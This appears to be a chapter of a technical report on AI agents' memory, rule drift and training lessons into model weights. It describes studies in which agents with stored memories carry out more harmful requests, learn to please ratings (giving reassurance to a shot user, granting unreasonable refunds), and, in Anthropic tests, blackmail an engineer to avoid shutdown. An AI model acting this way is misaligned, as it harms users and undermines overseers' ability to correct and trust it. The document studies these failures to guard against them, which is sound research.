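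An experiment on office purchasing gives this objection some support. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a toner supplier. Environmental law favored certified suppliers, which charged almost twice as much. When the system prompt said that the law "requires" a certified supplier, ten models complied every time and the other two complied 96 and 83 percent of the time. When it said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation for such purchases, the models' compliance ranged from 19 to 100 percent. But that sentence, as the paper quotes it, doesn't mention certification, so missing information may explain part of the drop.

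Adding a small, unlikely fine to the command left five models at 100 percent compliance but reduced Gemini 3 Flash from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4 31B from 100 to 48. Okamoto and colleagues' explanation is that the models treated the fine as a price and found it cheaper than the certified supplier. A fine is a reason to obey a rule, not the rule's purpose, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the prompt had explained what the law was meant to protect.

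Commands also have limits when the situation changes. One test kept the purchase the same and added one sentence, in which an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. This is the easiest kind of generalization, yet with neutral wording and a small fine, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time. Adding an order to follow the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one of the 12 models.

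A precise rule also doesn't help if the agent can't work out how it applies. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) put an explicit decision rule for poker into the prompts of three models, and none of them followed it reliably more often than they did with other prompts. Claude Haiku tended to misapply the rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied it, but its estimates of a hand's chance of winning were too unreliable for the rule to help.

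The evidence for bare commands comes from experiments that tested whether an agent follows a rule in the kind of situation it was written for. In these experiments, which covered toner purchases, code comments and the financial and support tasks of DC-Bench, adding a reason left compliance about the same or slightly lower. The argument for reasons concerns situations that the rule's author didn't foresee, and none of these experiments compared the same rule with and without its purpose in such situations. The claim that reasons generalize better is therefore plausible but largely untested for written instructions.

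A lesson's wording and its breadth are also separate choices, so a command can apply broadly. The insight that helped repair Django was a command, "Create quick self-contained tests", and it carried over from contest problems to a large web framework. For the database, a team could write a broad command: "Before any command that changes or deletes stored data, print the host name that the server reports. If it is a live host, continue only if the task names an approved change to that database."

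This rule covers the invoices table and a bulk deletion, and it allows Sunday's migration, but it doesn't cover the newsletter. A broader rule to verify the target of any action that can't be undone would cover the newsletter too, but the agent would have to decide what counts as verifying. A team would have to test each version on a mislabeled mailing list and an approved migration, as well as on another mislabeled database, to find out which is better.

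## How memories and rules drift over time

A team can test a rule on a mislabeled database and an approved migration before adopting it. Afterwards, the agent keeps adding notes and people keep editing the policy file, so six months later the agent may behave differently than it did in testing. Drift is a change in behavior that builds up over time without the people responsible choosing it.

### Telling drift from learning

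Learning changes behavior too, and nobody chooses every lesson separately. A team that gives an agent a memory folder hopes the agent will find ways of working that the team hadn't thought of. A practical test for telling learning from drift is whether the people responsible would accept the change if they saw the old behavior, the new behavior, and the consequences. The change is drift if they would reject it and learning otherwise.

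Suppose the agent used to read several setup documents to work out which database it was connected to. After a few weeks, it notes that a single command prints the server's host name and uses that command from then on. The team would accept this shortcut because it is faster and protects the orders table at least as well.

Now suppose the agent has run that command before 40 migrations and found the test copy every time. It writes a note that the check always passes and that routine migrations don't need it. The team would reject this change, because the check exists for the rare occasion when a setting is misleading.

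The two notes look similar because both come from real experience, save time, and have not yet caused a session to fail. But 40 passes in a row are weak evidence for dropping a check. Even if 7 percent of migrations had a misleading address, a run of 40 without one would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055).

To apply the test, a team needs a record of how the agent used to behave. It could keep a fixed set of situations, including a mislabeled database, and run the agent through them every month. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a similar check that compares an agent's later answers and tool use with its first 20 interactions. But the paper's figures for how quickly agents drift come from a simulation, so they aren't evidence about real agents.

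### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

An agent can also become less careful about requests that have nothing to do with its lessons. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts. It ran on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds fixing reported software bugs. Without changing the model's weights, the researchers then put its strategies into its context and gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen test. The table gives the results as percentages.

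| Measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Malicious requests carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| Bugs fixed, in a sample of 50 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

With memory, the agent refused about 87 of the 160 requests instead of 159. A team that tracked only bug fixes would have seen the agent improve. The team would probably have accepted the seven additional bug fixes but not the loss of about 72 refusals, so this change fails the test.

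Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern more widely. Seven models built up memories from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing simulated household chores. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three safety tests. The models carried out more of these requests with memory than without it in all 21 combinations of model and test.

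A longer context can make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control on five of the models, replacing the memories with an equal length of additional system instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models carried out in BrowserART, a test of agents that use a web browser. In this test, agents with memory added to it as they worked.

| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
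|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length therefore explains little of the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the memories' content, which is almost entirely advice on how to get things done. A memory of lighting a stove is harmless, but it also helps with a request to start a fire. Loading more memories at a time made GPT-4o less safe, even though each one was harmless.

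Some of the increase came from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious, although the harm would be the same. When Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, they found that some agents had previously failed only because their output was in the wrong format, and the memories showed them the right one. This was the main cause in 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, and in at most 17 percent of the browser cases.

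An agent with many stored refusals may turn down legitimate work, just as one whose memory holds mostly successes may become too willing to act. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful requests, GPT-4o carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks. For the agent that runs migrations, a useful memory would therefore include some occasions when it stopped and asked, and some when it checked and went ahead.

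### Learning to please the metric

Memories can mislead an agent more directly when they record a score. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of the agent's past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. The history made an action look like a reliable way to get a high rating, although that action was wrong for the new request.

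In one case, a medical assistant's history showed that users gave low satisfaction ratings when it sent them to the emergency room. A user then reported having been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the same ratings but told the user to call emergency services, reasoning that the low scores probably came from people who hadn't needed to go.

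None of the seven models acted unsafely in these cases without the histories. With them, unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 23 for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's text puts all three models above 60 percent, but its table gives GPT-5 35 percent. The models' behavior also varied widely between types of case. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the high-rated action in all ten customer service cases and in none of the finance cases, where the requests included help with stealing from a grandmother. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger or crime triggers a model's safety training, while an unnecessary refund doesn't.

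People wrote these 40 histories to be misleading, so they show that models can fall for such a pattern, but not how often one arises. A second experiment let the pattern develop by itself. A customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated conversation, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

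The change may have been less sudden than it looked. If the agent had already started to act unsafely on 10 percent of requests, there would still have been a 35 percent chance of seeing no unsafe actions in ten test requests (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Still, the refund is a plausible trigger, and it shows how one bad lesson can spread. A company might tolerate a single generous refund, but it would be unlikely to accept an agent that gives refunds to customers who only ask about the exchange policy.

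Shao and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, an imposed rule that memories were for reference only and that the agents had to decide independently. Across the 40 cases, the rule lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. It also raised SE-Agent's refusals of malicious requests from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and the agent still fixed 60 percent of the bugs. The rule is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it recovered less than a third of the lost refusals.

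### Copying old work, mistakes included

An agent that keeps records of its past work may imitate them closely. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this experience-following and found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This is useful when the stored output was right. If it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and if it stores the result, it has a second bad example to copy.

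A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose each new task copies one stored record, and the agent stores every result. Let *a* be the chance of a mistake when the record is right, and *b* the chance when it is wrong. Over time, the share of wrong records *e* settles where

*e* = *a*(1 − *e*) + *be*, which gives *e* = *a* / (1 + *a* − *b*)

With invented values of *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, the agent eventually gets 33 percent of its tasks wrong, compared with 10 percent if all its records were right. A reviewer who keeps half of the wrong results out of memory lowers this long-run rate to about 16 percent, and one who keeps out nine in ten lowers it to about 11 percent.

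Xiong and colleagues tested different rules for adding records on three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its starting records | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
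|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the correct answer closely enough | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference for the third. Strict selection, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, was best for all three. But the researchers simulated that reviewer by comparing results with known answers, which an agent at work usually doesn't have. Using a language model as the reviewer nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, but the driving agent did worse with it than when it stored nothing new.

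To test whether copied mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same records but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent improved immediately. When it stored every record, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time, as it would if errors were spreading.

They also tried two rules for deleting records. The simpler one removes those that the agent has rarely used in a recent period. The other rates each record by what happened when the agent relied on it. It removes record *i* if the agent has used it more than *n* times and

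(1/*f*ᵢ) Σ Φ ≤ *β*

where *f*ᵢ is the number of uses, Φ is the score of each task in which the agent used the record, and *β* is a minimum average score. The next table gives accuracy with strict selection, and the number of records left at the end in parentheses.

| Records deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
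| Rarely used | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Both kinds | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Deleting records with poor results on later tasks helped all three agents. Some of these records had looked correct when the agent stored them but turned out to be bad examples for similar tasks. In the version published at the 2026 ACL conference, Xiong and colleagues describe these later results as quality labels for memory that take no extra work to collect, since the agent has to do the tasks anyway.

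The labels are only as reliable as the judge, however. When a language model judged the results, the same deletion rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, because the judge's errors sometimes led the rule to delete good records. A team without a reliable way to score results should probably be stricter about what it adds and more cautious about automatic deletion. Deleting rarely used records shrank memory by at least 60 percent in these tests and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but the tasks were frequent and similar. In other kinds of work, the first records deleted would include rarely used but important ones, such as a note about the one time a migration hit the live database.

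### Restoring a file without restoring the behavior

Restoring an earlier version of the text that seems responsible for drift may not be enough to reverse it if the agent has written other notes in the meantime. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* with a self-description, a file describing what kind of assistant an agent is. Some agents can edit this file themselves, but here the experimenter changed it.

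The edited description replaced an instruction to give careful answers that admitted uncertainty with one to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited description, the agent also went through conversations in which a user repeatedly asked for speed, and it could store these conversations in memory. Tallam then compared four conditions on five tasks where haste could do harm, such as deciding whether to release a barely tested fix. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7.

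| Condition | Description | Memories | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | From the edited period | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original again | From the edited period | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description brought the decisive style down only from 7.0 to 5.4, while the control scored 2.0. As a share of the original change, what remained was

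(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the change survived. Someone who checked only the description would have found the right text and might have assumed the agent was back to normal.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary because it used one family of models and five tasks. In one of the conversations, the user asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness, so an agent with that memory and the original description could be following the user's wish rather than showing a lasting effect of the edited description. Separating these explanations would require a condition in which the agent collected the same memories under the original description.

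A second pilot used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how far their answers differed from the control's. This time the memories were 50 general questions and answers about software. After the description was restored, the answers were still about as far from the control's as under the edited description alone. But Tallam acknowledges that this difference could come from having any extra text in the context rather than from leftover behavior. The pilot also compared each control answer with itself, so it didn't measure how much two answers to the same prompt would differ anyway.

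If someone changes a rule in March and reverses it in June, the notes from those three months still contain lessons that the agent learned under the changed rule. Under either reading of the first experiment, restoring the old behavior means reviewing those notes as well as the rules file.

### One note, rewritten several times

An agent can also drift without learning anything new, because a model keeps rewriting its old notes. Unlike context collapse, which destroys a memory in one step, this drift is so gradual that each version looks like a fair summary of the last. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes "mild spicy food". The note becomes "likes spicy food", then "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chili.

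The same thing could happen to a permission. In this invented example, a model shortens one note three times.

| Version | Text of the note | What the rewrite dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana said we can skip the backup for today's migration because it runs on the test copy. | |
| First rewrite | Ana allows skipping the backup for migrations on the test copy. | The permission was for one day. |
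| Second rewrite | Test migrations don't need a backup. | Ana gave the permission, and it was for one particular database. |
| Third rewrite | Backups are optional for routine migrations. | The permission covered only tests. |

Ana might accept the first rewrite, but she would reject the third, which would let the agent change the live database without a backup. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might approve all of them.

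Lam and colleagues measure this kind of drift as

δ = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*))

where *M* is the current memory and *K* is what it should mean. In practice, an unedited log of the original observations can stand in for *K*. *E* is an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists. If the lists point in the same direction, the similarity is 1 and the drift is 0.

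They propose comparing the memory with the log at regular intervals and correcting it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, they argue, the drift could reach *T*ε after *T* rewrites. Correcting the memory after every *N* rewrites keeps the drift near *N*ε, however long the agent runs. For ε = 0.01, the drift could reach 0.6 after 60 rewrites, but correcting after every five would keep it near 0.05, plus any error the corrections leave.

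The argument is sound in outline, but the errors can grow faster than this if ε is the δ between one version and the next. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the two lists. A rewrite that turns the list by 10 degrees gives a δ of only 0.015, but five such rewrites in the same direction turn it by 50 degrees and give a δ of 0.36, not the 0.076 obtained by adding the five separate δs. Steady drift in one direction, as with the spicy food, is easy to miss by comparing only neighboring versions, which makes the comparison with the original log more important.

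The measure may also miss dangerous changes. "Backups are optional for test migrations" and "Backups are optional for live migrations" share nearly all their words and could well get a high similarity score, though only the second is dangerous. The framework, which Lam and colleagues call SSGM, has a second safeguard that rejects a new note if it contradicts a set of protected facts. This would catch the third rewrite only if one of those facts was that live migrations need a backup. It could also reject a legitimate change, such as a user's new address. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a design with hypotheses for others to test, so there is no measurement yet of how well it works.

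Anthropic's dreaming already compares notes with session records, which is the right check as long as the records still exist. A simpler precaution is to leave some notes out of consolidation. Permissions are good candidates, because losing a small detail can make them much broader. The harness could store Ana's permission in her own words with an expiry date, and delete it the next day.

### Policy files that nobody meant to write

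A policy file changes only when someone edits it, and a team that keeps it with its code can see who changed which line. The file can still drift, because people approve edits one at a time and may never consider their combined effect.

Suppose the file starts in January with "Never run a migration on the live database." In March the team adds an exception for migrations that the lead developer has approved. In May the team drops the approval requirement for changes to indexes, which only speed up searches. In August, after a slow weekend repair, it does the same for urgent fixes outside working hours. Each exception solves a real problem, but together they allow an agent to change the live database on a Saturday night without asking anyone if it decides a fix is urgent, which the team would have rejected in January.

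Files also grow because adding a rule is easier than removing one. When Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's file grew from 5 behavioral rules to 18 in four weeks, the number of pairs that could conflict, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, rose from 10 to 153, and one pair did. At that pace, the file would have about 174 rules and 15,000 pairs after a year. Growth would probably slow as the team covered its common mistakes, but people are unlikely to check even a few hundred pairs before adding a rule.

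Some rules outlive their purpose, and people are more likely to notice this with prohibitions than with permissions. If a team bans migrations during a December sale and forgets to lift the ban, the agent will refuse a migration in January and someone will complain. If the team lets the agent skip the host name check because an old server takes a minute to answer, the agent will keep skipping it after a faster server makes the permission unnecessary. Nothing will remind anyone to remove the permission until a setting points to the wrong database.

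A rule's effect can change when a team switches models, even if its text stays the same. In tests by Tsuchida and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the prohibitive rule far less often than Claude Opus 5 did. A team that moved from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 to save money would find nothing in the file's history to explain the difference. A new model can also make an instruction unnecessary, like the one that told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes.

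Rereading the file won't reveal a change of this kind, so the team also has to test the agent's behavior. When the team writes a rule, it can save the situation that prompted the rule as a test, along with the action the agent should take. For the migration rule, that would be a copy of the project in which TEST_DB_URL points to a stand-in for the live database. The team can run the test whenever it edits the file, changes the model or consolidates the agent's notes. If the agent stops checking the host name, the team will find out without losing a table. If the agent passes just as reliably without the rule, the team has some reason to delete it.

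## Training a lesson into the model's weights

A developer who can change a model's weights can train the model until it acts on a lesson without reading it. The lesson then doesn't have to be loaded into the context, so it takes up no room there, compaction can't drop it, and the agent doesn't have to remember to open a file.

A trained lesson is harder to inspect, though. The note about the orders table is a few sentences long. After training, the same lesson consists of millions of small changes to the weights. Nobody can tell from those changes whether the model learned to check the host name or only to be overly cautious with orders, so the developer has to test it. The lesson also reaches everyone who uses those weights, whereas a policy file applies to one project. A team can delete a line from a file, but to remove a trained lesson it usually has to train the model again or return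 to an earlier copy of the weights and lose everything the model has learned since.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, eases some of these problems. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model would use a table of weights *W*, it uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter contains only 160,000. A harness can load an adapter for one user or one kind of task and take it out again, but people still can't read it.

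### Rewarding a model for useful training data

In SEAL, a model writes the text that it will train on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this text a self-edit. For facts, the method works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of its implications.
2. Training on each list produces a slightly different copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
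4. The original model then trains on the lists that led to the best answers, so that it learns to write more like them.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on encyclopedia passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
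| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's implications after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. With one passage, text from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, was clearly better than the small model's own text. It lost that clear advantage once SEAL had taught the small model what kind of text works. With 200 passages, the small model's own text was slightly better than GPT-4.1's even before SEAL training. SEAL's reward made a larger difference than which model wrote the text.

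SEAL can also teach a model to choose how it is trained. For eight abstract puzzles from the ARC family, another small model chose how to vary the example grids and which settings to use, such as the learning rate. After SEAL, 72.5 percent of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

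None of these tests involved a lesson about conduct. To use SEAL for the database example, a developer would need a set of trial migrations to score each candidate lesson. Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds and each round used 250 self-edits, so a single machine scoring them in turn would take two to three hours per round. People wrote the template that the model fills in, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes its own templates.

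SEAL also made the model forget. When it learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse.

### One adapter for each mistake

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Direction, a method that gives each mistake its own adapter so that new lessons don't overwrite old ones. When an agent fails a task, it is told only the general type of failure, such as a wrong answer or too many steps, and never sees the correct answer. It then reviews its record of the attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. Training on these examples produces an adapter of about 85 megabytes. The whole process takes about eight minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and most of that time is spent writing the examples.

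The harness stores the adapter with a description of the task. When the agent fails a similar task later, a small program compares the descriptions and loads the closest adapter for a second attempt. If that fails too, the agent tries once more without the adapter.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in percent.

| Test | First attempt | With Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
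| GAIA, research questions | 38.8 | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 51.7 | 65.5 |
| Claw-Eval, office work with tools | 64.4 | 73.3 |

Part of these gains comes from retrying. The agent retries only the tasks that a grader has marked as failed, so its score can't fall. On GAIA, three attempts without a lesson gained 10.9 points, compared with 17.0 for Self-Direction. Of the 28 GAIA tasks that Self-Direction recovered, the agent solved seven in the last attempt, after the harness had removed the adapter.

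The comparison with text is more interesting because it changes where the reflections are placed while keeping their author and evidence the same. On GAIA, agents scored 10.3 points higher with their reflections in adapters than with the same reflections in the context. The higher score includes seven tasks solved without an adapter, so the adapters may account for less than the full 10.3 points. Adapters also did better than a shared file of skills that the agent had distilled from its reflections. The full method recovered 27.7 percent of the failures, compared with 18.1 percent for the file.

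To test persistence, Kansal and colleagues gave the agent 185 tasks it had failed before, in three rounds with up to two attempts per round. It solved 35 of them in all three rounds with Self-Direction and 18 with plain retrying. Adapters roughly doubled the number of lasting corrections, but even with them the agent failed about four out of five tasks in at least one round.

Some lessons carried over to other tasks. With 28 adapters trained on easy GAIA questions, the agent solved 51.2 percent of 86 harder ones, up from 40.7 percent. A second attempt without adapters would have raised the score to only 43 percent. Training also helped with unfamiliar puzzles in Continual-ARC, where stored notes gave almost no benefit.

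Self-Direction still has the loading problem, because something has to choose which adapter to load. When the researchers loaded the least similar one, the agent recovered only 9.6 percent of its failures, fewer than it did by simply retrying. Putting all the lessons into one adapter removes the choice, but the agent then recovered at most 16.7 percent.

The harness loads no adapter for the first attempt at any task, to protect the model's existing abilities. That works for research questions, where a wrong answer does little harm. In the database example, the agent would delete the table again before the harness loaded the lesson. A developer could instead load the adapter before every migration, but would then need to be sure it was the right one.

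An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, whereas a team can give its notes to any model. Kansal and colleagues suggest keeping the written reflections anyway, since they are readable and a team can train on them later. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) examines which experience to train in and which to keep as notes. It turns a lesson into a pair of actions in the same situation, one that succeeded and one that failed, and trains the agent to prefer the successful one. For the migration, the successful action would be printing the host name, and the failed one would be running the command straight away.

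Training can also preserve an agent's gains from a better harness, the software around it. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), researchers improved a harness, recorded agents working in it, and trained adapters on the records. In the original harness, the better adapter for each of two small models raised scores on new tasks by about 0.13. A placebo adapter, trained on the same records with the agents' outputs shuffled among them, lowered the score by 0.227, so the effect depended on what the adapter was trained on.

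### What the model forgets while it learns

Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For an agent this could mean that it learns to check host names and becomes worse at refusing malicious requests. A model's own text should in theory do less damage than text from elsewhere. When a model trains on a sentence, the push on the score of each word is proportional to

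1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model already gave that word. A word that the model expected with a probability of 0.9 produces a push of 0.1, while one it gave a probability of 0.02 produces a push of 0.98. A model's own text consists mostly of words it expected, so training on that text changes the weights less.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how much training a model on one task worsens its performance on others. They trained small models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers throughout training and received a reward for correct ones. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests.

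| Model and trained task | Gain, larger model's text | Loss elsewhere | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
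| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in more than the source of the text, so Chen and colleagues tested other explanations. Removing the usual penalty for straying from the original model made little difference in most cases. A simpler form of reinforcement learning produced less learning but about as little forgetting.

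The most informative test varied when the model wrote the text. When the model wrote its answers once, before training began, and then imitated the correct ones, it still forgot a great deal. It forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The timing matters because, as training changes the model, its old answers become less and less like what it would write now.

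Self-Direction also writes its examples once and then trains on them, which is the condition that led to severe forgetting. So it is probably important that each adapter is separate and that the harness can remove it.

A model can also put someone else's lesson into its own words before training on it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees an expert's example. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for that answer toward the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answer, it learns from the expert's example without copying the wording.

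On a test of choosing the right software function, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42 percent of the problems alone and all of them when it could see the matching example. The model with the example in view served as the teacher. Its behavior differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats (a unit of difference between two sets of probabilities), while a model trained to imitate the examples directly differed by 1.26 nats. In a further experiment, a model learned three skills in a row from such a teacher without losing the earlier ones, while a model trained by direct imitation got worse at each skill once training on the next began.

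The evidence on this kind of training is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt. In training on programming problems, SDPO gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, the kind of reinforcement learning in the table above. Training on text the teacher had written once, at the start, caused more forgetting, as it did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

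Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Denser ≠ Better*, where they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The model learned mathematics faster with SDPO, which raised its score on a hard test from 32.7 to 56.4 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for GRPO. But after all four subjects, the SDPO-trained model's score on that test had fallen to 34.4 percent, and its tool use score was 9.9 percent, down from 48.9 percent before training. The GRPO-trained model ended above its starting level in every category.

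Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the teacher. It corrects every word of an answer, and the student copies the teacher's habits of phrasing and mistaken steps too. In most versions of the method, the teacher is also updated from the student, so errors can circulate between the two. When the teacher changed quickly, the model collapsed during the third subject. Keeping the teacher fixed for ten training steps at a time raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3 to 71.8 percent. An agent that stores its own mistakes as examples has much the same problem.

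The two studies of SDPO may both be right, because learning one subject is less likely to damage a model's existing abilities than learning four. *iSDFT* (2026) also cites several later studies in which a model that taught itself lost some of its reasoning or earlier abilities. Training a model on text it has freshly generated usually reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

### Training on written principles

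AI companies also use training to impose rules. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, teaches a model the text of the company's human-written safety policies. The model first answers difficult requests with the relevant policy in its context and reasons about how the policy applies. Another model selects the good answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the model-written reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown the text. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can see the policy.

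Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a long description of the values and behavior the company wants. The earlier version consisted mainly of explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version, explains its reasons and relies mostly on Claude's judgment rather than rules. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious harms because rules are more predictable and harder to argue away.

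Anthropic explains this preference partly by saying that rules can't cover every situation. It also argues that a model that learns to follow a narrow rule even where the rule makes no sense may draw a broader conclusion about what kind of assistant it is. The constitution's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. If Claude had to do this even when it didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

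*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of part of this idea at Anthropic, using invented situations that tempt an AI agent to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22 percent of the time. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Unethical actions |
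|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar temptations that the model resists | 15% |
| Similar temptations that the model resists while reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior alone taught the model surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. The researchers obtained answers with reasoning by telling the model to be honest, transparent and willing to leave decisions to people, then deleted these instructions before training. Examples of good behavior alone still taught the model little when the sets were the same size.

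In the most efficient examples, which were quite different from the test, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of conversations that tempted Claude to misbehave, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader check for bad behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

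This is better evidence for explaining values than any available for written instructions, where few tests have checked whether giving reasons helps in new situations. But it doesn't compare a rule with the same rule plus its purpose. The answers with reasoning also expressed more values than the others, and the tests cover only certain kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

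They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them designed for the tests. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone the earlier training before anyone used the model.

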